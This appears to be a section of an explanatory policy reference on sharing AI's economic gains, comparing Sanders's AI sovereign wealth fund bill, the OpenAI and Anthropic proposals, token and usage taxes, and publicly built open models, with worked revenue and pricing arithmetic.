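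A model's weights are non-rival, as the text of a book is, yet AI companies say they must charge for access because otherwise nobody would pay for the next model. The publisher of a travel guide can make the same argument. If non-rivalry is a reason to let everyone learn from books for free, it seems to be a reason to give everyone the weights too.

Defenders still have two decent answers. Losing customers to a better product is normal, and the law does not usually make the winner compensate the loser. AI companies also need fresh material, so they have a reason to pay for it, as Google does for Wikimedia's feed. I find the first answer more convincing for general knowledge than for expensive new work, such as investigative reporting, that a chatbot can summarise on the day it appears. The second mainly helps sellers large enough to negotiate. *Does the public's contribution give it a claim?*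 covers the legal and moral sides of the question.

### Cheap tools for workers and small firms

The remaining argument is that AI benefits people who use it to make other things. Zeytoon-Nejad compares AI to electricity, which did more for the economy through the factories and shops that used it than through the electricity industry. A small shop can rent the same model as a bank and get a passable contract, advertisement or translation without hiring a specialist. Some people will start businesses they could not have afforded before, and those businesses will need staff.

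There is good evidence that generative AI can help firms. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, ran randomised experiments on a large online retail platform over six months in 2023 and 2024, involving millions of users and products. The platform added generative AI to seven customer-facing parts of its business and showed the new version only to a random group. Sales rose by 0% to 16.3%, depending on how much the AI improved on what the platform already did. Some of the extra sales may have come from competing shops, so the whole economy probably gained less than the platform did.

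In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee in June that researchers had run trials or collected data in customer support, software, law, writing and education. Productivity gains have been harder to find in national statistics. The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review of the evidence, wrote at first in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains were not yet visible in those statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the American figures. So did Jason Furman, who had been President Obama's chief economist.

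One reason for the delay may be that people do not always use the time they save to produce more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a representative survey of Korean workers in which AI shortened working time, but the correlation between time saved and extra output was practically zero (0.008). Workers took some of the benefit as leisure or more enjoyable tasks. This gain goes to workers instead of owners, but employers may not tolerate it for long. AI could also make work less enjoyable if it takes over the tasks people like and they spend more of their time on the rest.

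Small firms may not keep their gains either. A shop that starts using AI to write its advertisements has an advantage over the shop next door only until that shop does the same. After that, both pay for a subscription and perhaps charge their customers less. Competition is supposed to work this way, and defenders of private development expect the same process to keep AI companies' profits low.

New tasks are the most hopeful part of the argument, but also the hardest to check, because nobody can list them in advance. They would have to appear in time for the people who need them and suit their skills. An illustrator who loses commissions at 55 gains little from a new job in another city that requires a programming course. Zeytoon-Nejad suggests that the workers most at risk may be competing more with other workers who use AI than with AI itself. If so, cheap access and training would help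 many of them, but not those whose customers no longer want to pay a human.

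## The case for private firms with shared proceeds

An illustrator who has lost most of her commissions gets nothing from the AI companies, however hard they compete. Supporters of shared proceeds can accept nearly all of the case for private development and still want the public to receive some of the money. The government could own shares in AI companies, though the shares would have value only if investors expected profits. Or it could charge for the use of AI, which would raise money even if no company made a profit.

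Sen. Sanders has three reasons for choosing shares, according to Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026). Shares would compensate everyone whose work trained the models, give the government votes inside the companies, and bring in money for dividends or public services. A tax could also fund the compensation, dividends, and public services, so the case for shares over taxes depends mostly on the votes.

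### How the Sanders bill would work

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would require AI companies to pay a tax in newly issued shares. The American Action Forum points out that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, giving the government half of the 200. If the company was worth $100 billion, its original owners' holding would fall to $50 billion, even though they kept all their shares. The Treasury would get the same mix of share classes as the existing owners, and therefore half the votes, enough to block a shareholder resolution but not to pass one alone.

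The bill would also tax every later issue of shares, including shares that a company gives its staff, although Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the tax as one-time. Suppose the $100 billion company raises $10 billion by selling new shares. It has to give the Treasury as many new shares as it sells to investors. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the Treasury owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves $45 billion for the original owners, $5 billion less than before. Half of whatever a company raises by selling shares would pass from its private owners to the public, so companies would probably borrow more or build less.

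The bill would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. That includes companies that develop or sell models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, run AI data centres, make chips or networking equipment for them, or build robots that work partly on their own. The American Action Forum objects that this would reach well beyond the leading firms. Reason (2026) correctly adds that a test based on receipts covers companies that have never made a profit, but it wrongly claims that the test includes money "from all sources". The bill counts only receipts from AI.

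The tax would take its full stake once a company's AI sales reached $200 million. If a robotics company worth $4 billion had AI sales of $199 million, selling another $2 million worth of robots would cost its owners $2 billion. They would have a strong reason to keep sales below the threshold, or to sell the company to one already paying the tax. A tax that took a small stake at $200 million and a larger one at higher sales would avoid most of this problem. Moving abroad to escape the tax would be harder, because the bill would treat a company that left as American if its managers stayed in the US and it kept at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there.

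Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from the rest, and the old parent could not keep a stake. Sanders wants the public to own half of a company's AI operations without also owning half of, say, its shops. But corporate break-ups usually take a year or more, and the same data centre may handle both email and AI. At the largest technology companies, the AI operations would also lose funding from the other businesses, which now pay for most of their data centres. They would have to borrow or sell shares instead, and the bill makes selling shares expensive.

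A seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote its shares and elect as many representatives to company boards as its votes allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives could put those goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

### What the fund would pay

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The bill allows Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so the payout would replace about 3% of their pay.

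The companies best known for their models would supply a fairly small part of the fund. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) puts OpenAI's value in November at $1.25 trillion, and investors expected Anthropic to be worth up to $2 trillion when it listed. Half of each company would come to about $1.6 trillion in total, which at 5% would pay each American about $240 a year. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, was worth about $5 trillion, so half of it would add $2.5 trillion. This weakens the idea that the fund repays people for their training data, because Nvidia has profited from the boom by selling hardware, not by copying books.

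It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The fund would hold only shares and the income from them, and under the bill no payout may require the sale of shares. Because the public would own only half of the companies, they would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to pay out $350 billion from dividends alone. OpenAI is still losing money, and Amazon's free cash flow is negative. The commission could choose to sell shares, but if it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake and voting power would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Unless the companies start paying very large dividends, the public could not both receive the $1,000 and keep its half of the votes.

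The payment would also rise and fall with the value of the shares. Suppose the shares are worth $7 trillion for the first half of a year and then lose half their value. The average for that year is $5.25 trillion, so the payment falls to about $770, and then to about $510 the following year. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is right in the sense that the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payment would still get less.

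The bill also does not guarantee anyone a cheque. Congress would decide each year how to divide the money between direct payments and things like health care, education and housing. People would receive the $1,000 if Congress spent all the money on direct payments.

### Norway and Alaska

Sanders and his supporters compare the plan to sovereign wealth funds, state-owned investment funds whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar, summarises their history in Prospect. Texas created the first in the mid-19th century, when it used money from land sales to pay for schools. Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue. The fund now holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 for each Norwegian, spread across thousands of companies worldwide, and it helps pay for the country's welfare state.

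Alaska's fund, which also began with oil, pays residents directly. It has done so since 1982, and this year's payment is $1,200 (Fortune, 2026). The Sanders bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. So even a long-established dividend fell by about 70% in three years. Alaska's legislature sets the amount in its budget, as Congress would under the Sanders bill.

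Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that these funds invested money from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders answers that the training data was a public resource too (see *Does the public's contribution give it a claim?*). The funds also carry different risks. Norway sells oil, which has a volatile price, and invests in a little of almost everything so that its pensions don't depend on oil. Sanders's fund would hold shares in one industry and would be under pressure never to sell them.

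### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

In April 2026 OpenAI published proposals that included a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* welcomes the idea, arguing that wealth will increasingly go to whoever owns the machines. The fund could hold a diversified mix of long-term investments, so it would resemble Norway's fund more than Sanders's would. But OpenAI leaves governments and AI companies to work out together where the money would come from, and Tech Policy Press criticises the mechanisms as vague. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

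Funding is the hardest part. The US government runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to buy shares at market price. If companies donated shares, they would choose how much to give. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each donate 5% of their shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion, enough for a single payment of about $180 per American. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $9 a year. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, reports that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would have made the same stake worth $70 billion, or $7.5 billion more.

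Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to how many people are out of work. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, the policies change as unemployment rises:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies; insurance that tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs; tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
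| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; payments for basic needs; rules to slow the pace of displacement |
| Above any past peak | Perhaps taxes on tokens, compute or AI revenue; perhaps a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund |

The government has begun opening investment accounts for newborns, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that they can hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to adults, starting with young people entering work and those in the most exposed jobs, and to let people draw on them for retraining or moving house. It admits that the accounts grow slowly. If the government puts $1,000 into an account that earns 7% a year, a baby will have about $3,400 at 18, but someone who loses a job next year will have $1,070. For people in mid-career, the wage insurance would matter much more.

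The unemployment thresholds miss workers who still have work but earn much less, a weakness Anthropic partly acknowledges. A translator whose income has fallen from $60,000 to $30,000 still counts as employed. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch pay and the labour share too, but it keeps unemployment as the main trigger.

Anthropic puts the measures that would cost it most, taxes on AI use, last. It lists them only for the worst case and says it is "not yet ready to advocate" any specific policy for that case. Waiting is reasonable if mass unemployment never comes, but a new tax takes time to pass, and AI companies may be harder to tax once they are richer. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, and has committed $350 million, about a dollar per American, to research and a fellowship programme.

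Sanders's bill overstates how far Anthropic agrees with him. It lists the company among industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund, but the words it quotes come from Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), a collection of other people's ideas. The company wrote there that these ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions.

### Charging for use

A token tax is a charge on the amount of output an AI service sells. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, explain why governments might need one. They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing wages, as a share of the whole economy:

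maximum wage tax = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable pay shrinks when the tax rises. If ε = 0.5 and workers receive 60% of all income, the government can raise at most 0.6/1.3, or 46%, of the economy's output by taxing pay. If workers' share falls to 11%, as in the worst case of the earlier wage example, the limit is about 10%. To raise more, governments would have to tax something else.

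Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on the price of tokens. At 10%, an AI company that charges a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax. It would first try to check the count from outside the model, then fall back on a standard rate based on average use, and finally inspect the system itself. A percentage tax doesn't seem to need such elaborate checks, since the tax office could look at the company's sales, as it does for a sales tax. The checks would matter more for subscriptions, where customers pay a flat price however many tokens they use.

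Any country can collect the tax, which is an advantage over shares. Kenya could tax what Kenyans buy from OpenAI, but it cannot demand half of the company. Sanders's bill would pay only Americans, although it states that AI draws on the knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity".

The weak point of the tax is that only final consumers would pay it. Irwin and colleagues limit it this way to avoid discouraging business investment, but they also justify the tax as a way to remove the incentive to replace workers with more lightly taxed machines. A company that replaces its translators with a model would pay nothing, because it is a business customer, while a student using a chatbot for homework would pay. The tax could still raise money, but it would do little to protect jobs. Irwin and colleagues also leave open how to tax a company that runs an open-weight model on its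 own computers, since it buys no tokens.

Others would tax what AI consumes. Sen. Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on the electricity that data centres use, which officials can measure without inspecting AI models. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens while people are still the main consumers, and switch to compute if AI systems themselves come to use most of the economy's resources.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed an early version of a usage charge in *The AI Dividend* (2023). Large companies would pay $0.001 for each word their models generated, and a similar fee for images. The government would split the money equally among all US residents every few months. Small businesses and hobbyists would pay nothing, and companies that paid would receive a licence to train on public data. Schneier and Raghavan argued for equal shares because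 nobody can trace which contributor's work shaped a given answer, and because paying contributors by the word would encourage them to produce rubbish.

They expected the fee to pay each person a couple of hundred dollars a year. At a tenth of a cent per word, paying $200 would require companies to generate 200,000 words subject to the fee each year for every resident, or about 550 a day. That volume is plausible for a popular technology at 2023 prices, but not with the fee added. OpenAI then sold 750,000 words for about $2, and the fee on them would have been $750. A reader made roughly this calculation in the comments under the essay. Most people who used the models to sort emails or hold long conversations would have stopped.

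The same fee would affect more valuable work less. It would add $1.50 to a 1,500-word market report that sells for $10. A fixed charge per word takes the largest share of the price from cheap uses, and that share grows as prices fall. A percentage tax avoids this, but its revenue falls with prices.

### Who ends up with the money

The table compares how much each proposal would raise in the US. The token tax estimate assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic keep selling at their rate in the third quarter of 2026, about $108 billion a year combined, and that the tax covers all their sales, including those to businesses and to customers abroad.

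| Proposal | Raised per year | Per American |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders fund, paying out 5% of $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,020 |
| AI Dividend, by its authors' estimate | about $70 billion | about $200 |
| Token tax of 10% on OpenAI and Anthropic | $10.8 billion | about $32 |
| 5% of OpenAI, paying out 5% of its value | $3.1 billion | about $9 |

The token tax raises so little because investors value AI companies at many times their current sales. To match Sanders's fund, the tax rate would have to be over 300%. But the $350 billion depends on investors being right about the future, and if they are, sales will grow and the tax will raise more.

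Even the largest sum would do little for a person who had lost a job. The average gain of $1,020 would go equally to a displaced illustrator and to a surgeon whose work has barely changed. If AI wiped out 3% of all wages, the government could replace the lost pay in full by giving the whole $350 billion to the people who had lost it. An equal split would give a worker who had earned $60,000 less than 2% of that pay. Anthropic's wage insurance is better targeted at displaced workers, though it needs officials to decide who lost work and why.

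Falling prices also reduce what the public earns from shares, but not what it earns from a fixed tax. In the example of the 50-dollar report, the monopolist kept $39. If the public owned half the company, it would get $19.50, almost the same as from a $20 charge. If competitors then pushed the price down to cost, the profit would disappear and the public's shares would earn nothing, while a $20 charge would still bring in $20. The writer would have lost just as much work as before.

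Shares in AI companies are good insurance for workers if displacement makes those companies rich. A fall in share prices also matters less if it happens because AI is less useful than people hoped, since fewer workers will have lost their jobs. Shares are poor insurance if AI replaces people cheaply and the savings go to customers. Advocates of competition expect this outcome, so they should prefer a tax if they want to help displaced workers.

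If the public owned half of every AI company, it would also have a reason to dislike low prices. The American Action Forum warns that government representatives on the boards of rival companies could lead them to coordinate, which is why US law generally forbids one person from being a director of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies, and fair competition is one of its official goals. But the representatives would all answer to the same commission, and the fund would lose money on every company involved in a price war.

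### A government that owns what it regulates

Some of the strongest criticism of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan comes from people who share his aims. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) agree that AI is concentrating wealth and power, but argue that owning shares would lead the government to side with the companies. If the public owned half of Nvidia's next $5 trillion in value, the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible, just as its other investors do. Officials would have a reason to drop regulations, tolerate the mistreatment of workers and push AI into places where it does not belong.

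Their main example is Norway, whose fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, the government's dependence on these companies has held back its climate policy, and the fund's ownership has not made the companies greener. Zuckerman adds that Norway still issues licences to drill in the Arctic and has promised to develop its oil industry rather than dismantle it.

Norway's government depends on its oil industry, but not because of shares. The money in its fund comes mostly from taxes on oil companies and the state's direct ownership of part of the oil fields, and the fund buys its shares abroad. Nathan Sanders and Schneier recommend a tax, but a government that relied on a token tax would also want people to use more tokens. Irwin and colleagues describe the extreme form of this danger, in which a state that lives on oil money no longer needs its citizens' work and so stops looking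 after them. They want governments to pass AI taxes before that can happen, but don't explain why a state that lived on AI taxes would behave better.

A government that owns shares in an AI company has more to lose from safety rules than one that taxes the company's sales, because the value of shares depends on profit. Suppose a company sells $50 billion of AI a year at a cost of $40 billion, and a new safety rule adds $2 billion to its costs. Its profit falls by a fifth, and its share price will probably fall by a similar proportion, so a government that owned half the company would lose a great deal by passing the rule. A 10% tax on sales would still bring in $5 billion. A government that taxes AI sales may want more AI to be sold, but it has less reason to want AI to be cheap to make.

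Zuckerman reads Altman's offer of 5% in this light. A government that held hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would hesitate to regulate the companies strictly, and might protect them by banning Chinese models on national security grounds. He suggests that the stake might best be understood as a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". The sums make this at least plausible. Giving away 5% costs OpenAI's owners 5% of the company, so they would come out ahead if it prevented rules that would have cost them 6%. This does not show what Altman intends, and an offer can be both generous and useful. (For the talks over a 5% stake, see *Who would hold control, and what can be enacted?*)

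A 5% stake may be worse in this respect than a 50% one, because it gives the government enough money at risk to care about the share price but too few votes to change what the company does. Nathan Sanders and Schneier point out that American public pension funds hold shares in many companies but seldom use them for public ends, because their managers have a legal duty to earn returns. Sanders's bill addresses this by allowing its representatives to put safety or workers ahead of profit. But it can't bind Congress, which would decide both how to regulate AI and how to spend the fund's money, and voters would notice a cut in their payments sooner than an improvement in AI safety.

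Defenders of public ownership think critics give too little weight to its non-financial benefits to the public. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, published in The Nation, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that government stakes in big companies have civic benefits. The government already owns such stakes. According to Fortune, the Trump administration has made 30 of these deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, in industries including defence, energy, semiconductors and critical minerals. DeHaven objects that the government cannot be neutral towards AI companies if it owns them, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and sometimes sues them. That is a fair worry, but the government is not neutral now, since it is one of their customers and wants them to beat their Chinese rivals.

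Government shareholdings are easier to defend when companies give up the shares in return for something. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that in 2022 Sanders and Warren tried to make semiconductor companies that took subsidies give the government shares, debt or the right to buy shares. Their amendment failed, but the government could attach a similar condition to cheap public land, power or loans for data centres, and companies could refuse the deal. This would raise far less than $7 trillion.

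Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather use taxes to share the proceeds and, separately, a publicly run AI service to influence how companies behave (see *The case for publicly built models*). Their plan gives the public no vote inside the private companies, so it would work only if the public service were good enough for customers to switch to it.

### Who would run the fund

The worry that politicians would misuse a public shareholding is much older than AI. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank at Stanford University, gives the example of the Social Security Act of 1935, which planned a large reserve funded by payroll taxes. Some policymakers wanted to invest the reserve in company shares and bonds. The Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg, who supported Social Security, feared that this would give Washington too much power over business, and many New Deal supporters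 shared his concern. Congress restricted the reserve to government bonds and within four years had largely given up on building it.

The essay's best example of a solution is the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board. Parliament created it in 1997, and it manages more than 700 billion Canadian dollars. An independent process selects its directors for their expertise, the directors choose the managers, and the government cannot easily change the rules without agreement from the provinces. Norway's fund also has a good reputation, but the country's parliament still argues about which companies the fund should refuse to own.

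Sanders's commission has some of the same protections. Commissioners would serve for five years, and the President could remove them only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency. They could not own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after leaving office. They would publish every vote, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party.

However, Canada's board tries to earn a return, while Sanders's commission would have to weigh five goals that often conflict. If an AI company wanted to close an office and spend the savings on safety research, worker welfare would count against the plan and public safety would count for it, and the bill doesn't rank its goals. The commissioners would have to make a political choice, which is the point of giving the public votes, but whoever held office would also care a great deal about the commission as a result.

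The President would choose the commission's members from seven lists, four written by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House. Sanders's office calls these lists bipartisan, but the minority party would only have to be consulted on five of them, not including those for the chair and vice-chair. A party that controlled the White House and both chambers could pick the commission's leaders and a majority of its members, and that majority would control half the votes in every large AI company in the country.

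## The case for publicly built models

Some critics of the AI companies want public institutions to build their own models rather than take shares in the companies. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who prefer this approach to Bernie Sanders's fund, seem to have coined the phrase "public AI" in 2023. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of researchers and advocates, then gave it a definition that later proposals build on.

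By this definition, a public AI system offers public access, meaning everyone can use it free or at cost, and public accountability, meaning the public has ultimate control over its development. It is also a permanent public good, with funding and governance that stop anyone from closing it off later. The network wants permanence because of sites like Reddit and Twitter, whose users spent years building what looked like a commons before the owners needed a return and began to restrict it. State ownership is the simplest safeguard, but the network would also accept charities or private partners that gave up control.

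Governments could supply resources such as computing time and datasets to anyone who wants to build a model. They could run a complete service to rival ChatGPT, much as the BBC rivals commercial broadcasters, though in 2024 the network could not name an existing one. Or they could pay for things that companies neglect, such as a medical model for people who rarely see a doctor.

### How public is a model?

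Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, turn the definition into three tests:

- **Public attributes:** can anyone use the system, inspect it and connect other software to it?
- **Public functions:** does it serve public goals, such as education or research, as well as customers?
- **Public control:** does the public oversee it, fund it or produce it?

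A system can pass one test and fail another. A company can use open-source software for purely private ends, and a hospital can do public good with a closed model. Sieker and colleagues do not insist on state ownership, but they call public control the minimum condition for public infrastructure. They then arrange existing projects on a "gradient of publicness":

| Level | Arrangement | Their example |
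|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company shares a component | PyTorch, Meta's software for building models |
| 2 | A company runs a platform with public aims | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets |
| 3 | Public computing centres | The European Union's AI Factories |
| 4 | Public datasets and tools | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech |
| 5 | A fully open model on commercial computers | OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI |
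| 6 | A fully open model on public computers | Alia, from a public research centre in Barcelona |

Meta's Llama models belong at level 1 at best. Meta discloses little about their training data and makes every decision about them.

OLMo is at level 5 because the institute trained it on Google's machines. But Sieker and colleagues also mention a 2024 version that used LUMI, a European public supercomputer, which would put it close to level 6. The two versions had the same developer and were equally open, so their levels differ only because of whose computers they used.

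The Swiss model Apertus came out after the white paper. Researchers at Swiss universities built it on public supercomputers, so it belongs at level 6. According to Tan and colleagues, its main host is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that relies on donated computing power from several countries. Although the Swiss public controls how Apertus is made, its users depend on donors to run it.

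Levels 1 and 2 of the gradient involve little public control, so by the white paper's own standard they are not public infrastructure. The gradient also has no place for a closed model that the public owns. If Bernie Sanders's fund held half the votes in OpenAI, the public would have more control over ChatGPT than it has over Llama, but nobody could download it.

### Compute, data and models

Sieker and colleagues recommend three pathways towards public AI, one for each main ingredient.

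Supporters of publicly built models want public supercomputers to give computing time to fully open projects and universities, with conditions attached. Governments now tend to buy hardware without deciding who should use it or for what. But even a public data centre depends on private suppliers, since most AI developers use Nvidia's chips and one Taiwanese company made 90% of the world's advanced logic chips in 2024.

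Data is cheaper than computing power, and a government can share it without relying on a chip supplier. Some datasets can be open to everyone. For others, the white paper proposes public data commons, in which a trusted institution decides who may use the data and on what terms. The broadcaster Te Hiku Media has done something similar with recordings of the Māori language, to keep outsiders from exploiting them.

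The white paper recommends many small models for neglected needs and one large "capstone" model. Singapore's SEA-LION, which covers Southeast Asian languages including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, is a good example of a small model. The capstone would be permanently open and stay as close as possible to the strongest private models in capability. Its budget would cover the cost of running it.

Sieker and colleagues also warn that a new model can become obsolete very quickly, and that governments should not race the commercial labs. This is hard to reconcile with the capstone, because private companies decide how fast the frontier moves, and anyone who wants to stay near it has to keep up with them. A government could settle for a model a year or two behind, but whether that is good enough depends on what people want to use it for (see *Can shared models be good enough, used and safe?*).

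### Why releasing the weights is not enough

Tan and colleagues argue that governments still need to build models even though companies already give away good open-weight ones, because AI differs from earlier open-source software. A programmer with an ordinary computer can run Linux, find a fault, fix it and share the correction, but few people can do the same for a large model.

Training is the best-known expense, but post-training, safety work, updates and connections to search engines and other tools also cost money. A company with a popular chatbot collects data for post-training from its users every day, whereas the users of an open model are scattered across many hosts that rarely share their records.

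Somebody has to pay for inference. Suppose each request costs a tenth of a cent and 10 million people make 20 requests a day. That comes to $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. Linux's developers avoid this cost because users run the software on their own computers. Tan and colleagues compare an open model to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide.

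They also describe how closed companies benefit from open projects. Many programmers use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software. A subscription costs much less than paying for each request, but it usually requires the company's own program. When a volunteer uses that program to improve open-source software, the company can record every instruction and correction, which are valuable data for its next model.

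Download figures give some support to the idea that money matters. In late January 2026, one of Meta's small Llama models had 6 million downloads a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and 170,000 for a version of OLMo. However, a language-and-audio model that the non-profit LAION trained on public supercomputers had 14 million. Software may download the same file repeatedly, so these figures do not measure how many people use a model, but LAION's success suggests that non-profits can compete when someone provides the computers.

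Tan and colleagues want public funding for post-training and inference as well as for the initial training run. They argue that today's free models are not enough because companies are already pulling back from offering them. Meta has reportedly turned towards closed models, and in April 2026 Alibaba withdrew free access to its coding tool. Existing copies will remain, so the danger is that the public will be left with ageing models.

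Public money for inference would also help the companies. If a government pays to run Llama, Meta gets a wider audience for its model at no cost. Tan and colleagues see this as a reason for such companies to support public AI. But unless the government asked for something in return, taxpayers would pay to spread a model they have no say over.

### A baseline for private companies

The Roosevelt Institute's *The Public Options Tool Kit* defines a public option as a government programme that provides an important service at a reasonable cost alongside private providers. Vanderbilt University's *Project on Public Options and Governance* gives as examples public golf courses and the US Postal Service, which competes with FedEx and UPS. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* applies the idea to foundation models. Companies could still sell AI, but they would have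 to match or beat the government's service on price, quality and ethics.

The market report from the start of this reference shows how this should work. A writer charges $50, a model can produce the report for $10, and a private monopolist charges $49. Now a public service offers the same report for $10. If it is just as good, if buyers know what they are getting and if they can switch freely, the monopolist has to charge $10 too. Otherwise, the most it can charge is roughly:

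private price = public price + quality gap + doubt + cost of switching

The price still can't go above $49, because the buyer would go back to the writer.

| What goes wrong | Highest private price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 |
| The public report is worse, and the buyer has to spend $15 correcting it | $25 |
| The buyer doubts the public service, which adds $10 to the expected cost | $20 |
| Switching costs $20 per report | $30 |
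| All of these at once | $49 |

A public model can be useful even if it is worse than the private one. If the quality gap is worth $15 to buyers, they could all stay with the private company and pay $24 less than before. Once the gap reaches $39, the public model has no effect on the price.

Doubt can raise a buyer's expected cost even when the public service is excellent. If a buyer fears that one public report in five will be useless and that each replacement will cost $50, that adds $10 to the expected cost of every report. The buyer may also wonder who will see the company's data or whether the next government will close the service. Published tests and a budget that lasts several years would help.

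The cost of switching, per report, falls as a customer buys more. If a business has to spend $2,000 adapting its software, that adds $20 to each of 100 reports, but only $2 to each of 1,000. A new customer has nothing to adapt, so the private company has to offer them a price of about $10, which it can raise once they depend on it. The Public AI Network proposes common standards for moving data and software between models. If switching is the main problem, such standards could lower prices more than a better public model would.

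The public service also needs enough computers. If it can handle only a tenth of the demand, the private company can let it fill up and charge everyone else $49. Schneier on Security lists who gets access during a shortage as a question for public oversight, but a service that regularly turns customers away will do little to restrain prices.

All this assumes that a monopolist would otherwise set the price. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already push each other's prices down towards cost, a public option can't lower them much, and the argument for it has to rest on other grounds.

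Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier admit that the Swiss model Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest private models on performance, but argue that it is far better on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European rules. Its developers used appropriately licensed data and renewable energy. Private companies will have to match these standards only if enough customers care, since a company whose customers mostly want the best answers can keep them by offering better quality. A law, however, could require every company to disclose its training data, whatever customers prefer. Tan and colleagues reply that regulation can restrain harmful conduct but does not guarantee anyone access to a good model, which is a reason to have both regulation and public models.

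Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in August, suggesting in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. So far investors have done the opposite, paying a record sum for Anthropic's shares in November.

### The national security case

The US government is a large customer for AI, so some arguments for a public model would hold even if no private citizen used it. Sitaraman and Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that a government that relies on a few companies becomes vulnerable to their decisions. They cite Elon Musk, who acknowledged refusing satellite service for a Ukrainian attack. An AI supplier could likewise withhold its model over a political disagreement, or raise its price once the armed forces depended on it.

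If the government could build its own systems, contractors would have to compete with that option. The government would also employ people who understood the technology well enough to tell a good offer from a bad one. The public system again acts as a competitive baseline, but because there is only one buyer, a fairly small public operation might be enough. Sitaraman and Pascal would add rules to stop chip makers, cloud companies and model developers from favouring their own businesses in neighbouring markets.

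Supporters of publicly built models think that private companies invest too little in safety research, and that if a dangerously powerful system appears, public employees in a secure facility should be the first to deal with it. The government has long experience of guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples, while a company has a commercial reason to release its products early.

Reducing the government's dependence on contractors is a good argument for public capacity, but not for public access. A secret model in a classified laboratory would reduce that dependence but fail the Public AI Network's first requirement, which is public access. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that US agencies have spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI.

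Existing American programmes do not provide much independence from the dominant companies. Sitaraman and Pascal point out that the National AI Research Resource relies on those companies to contribute the computing time it gives researchers.

### An Airbus or a CERN for AI

Few countries can afford to build a leading model, and European governments have split their money among separate projects. According to Tan and colleagues, public computing grants supported separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Italian, and none of the projects had enough compute to reach the frontier. Ten governments with $50 million each could train ten modest models, or they could pool their money to train one leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

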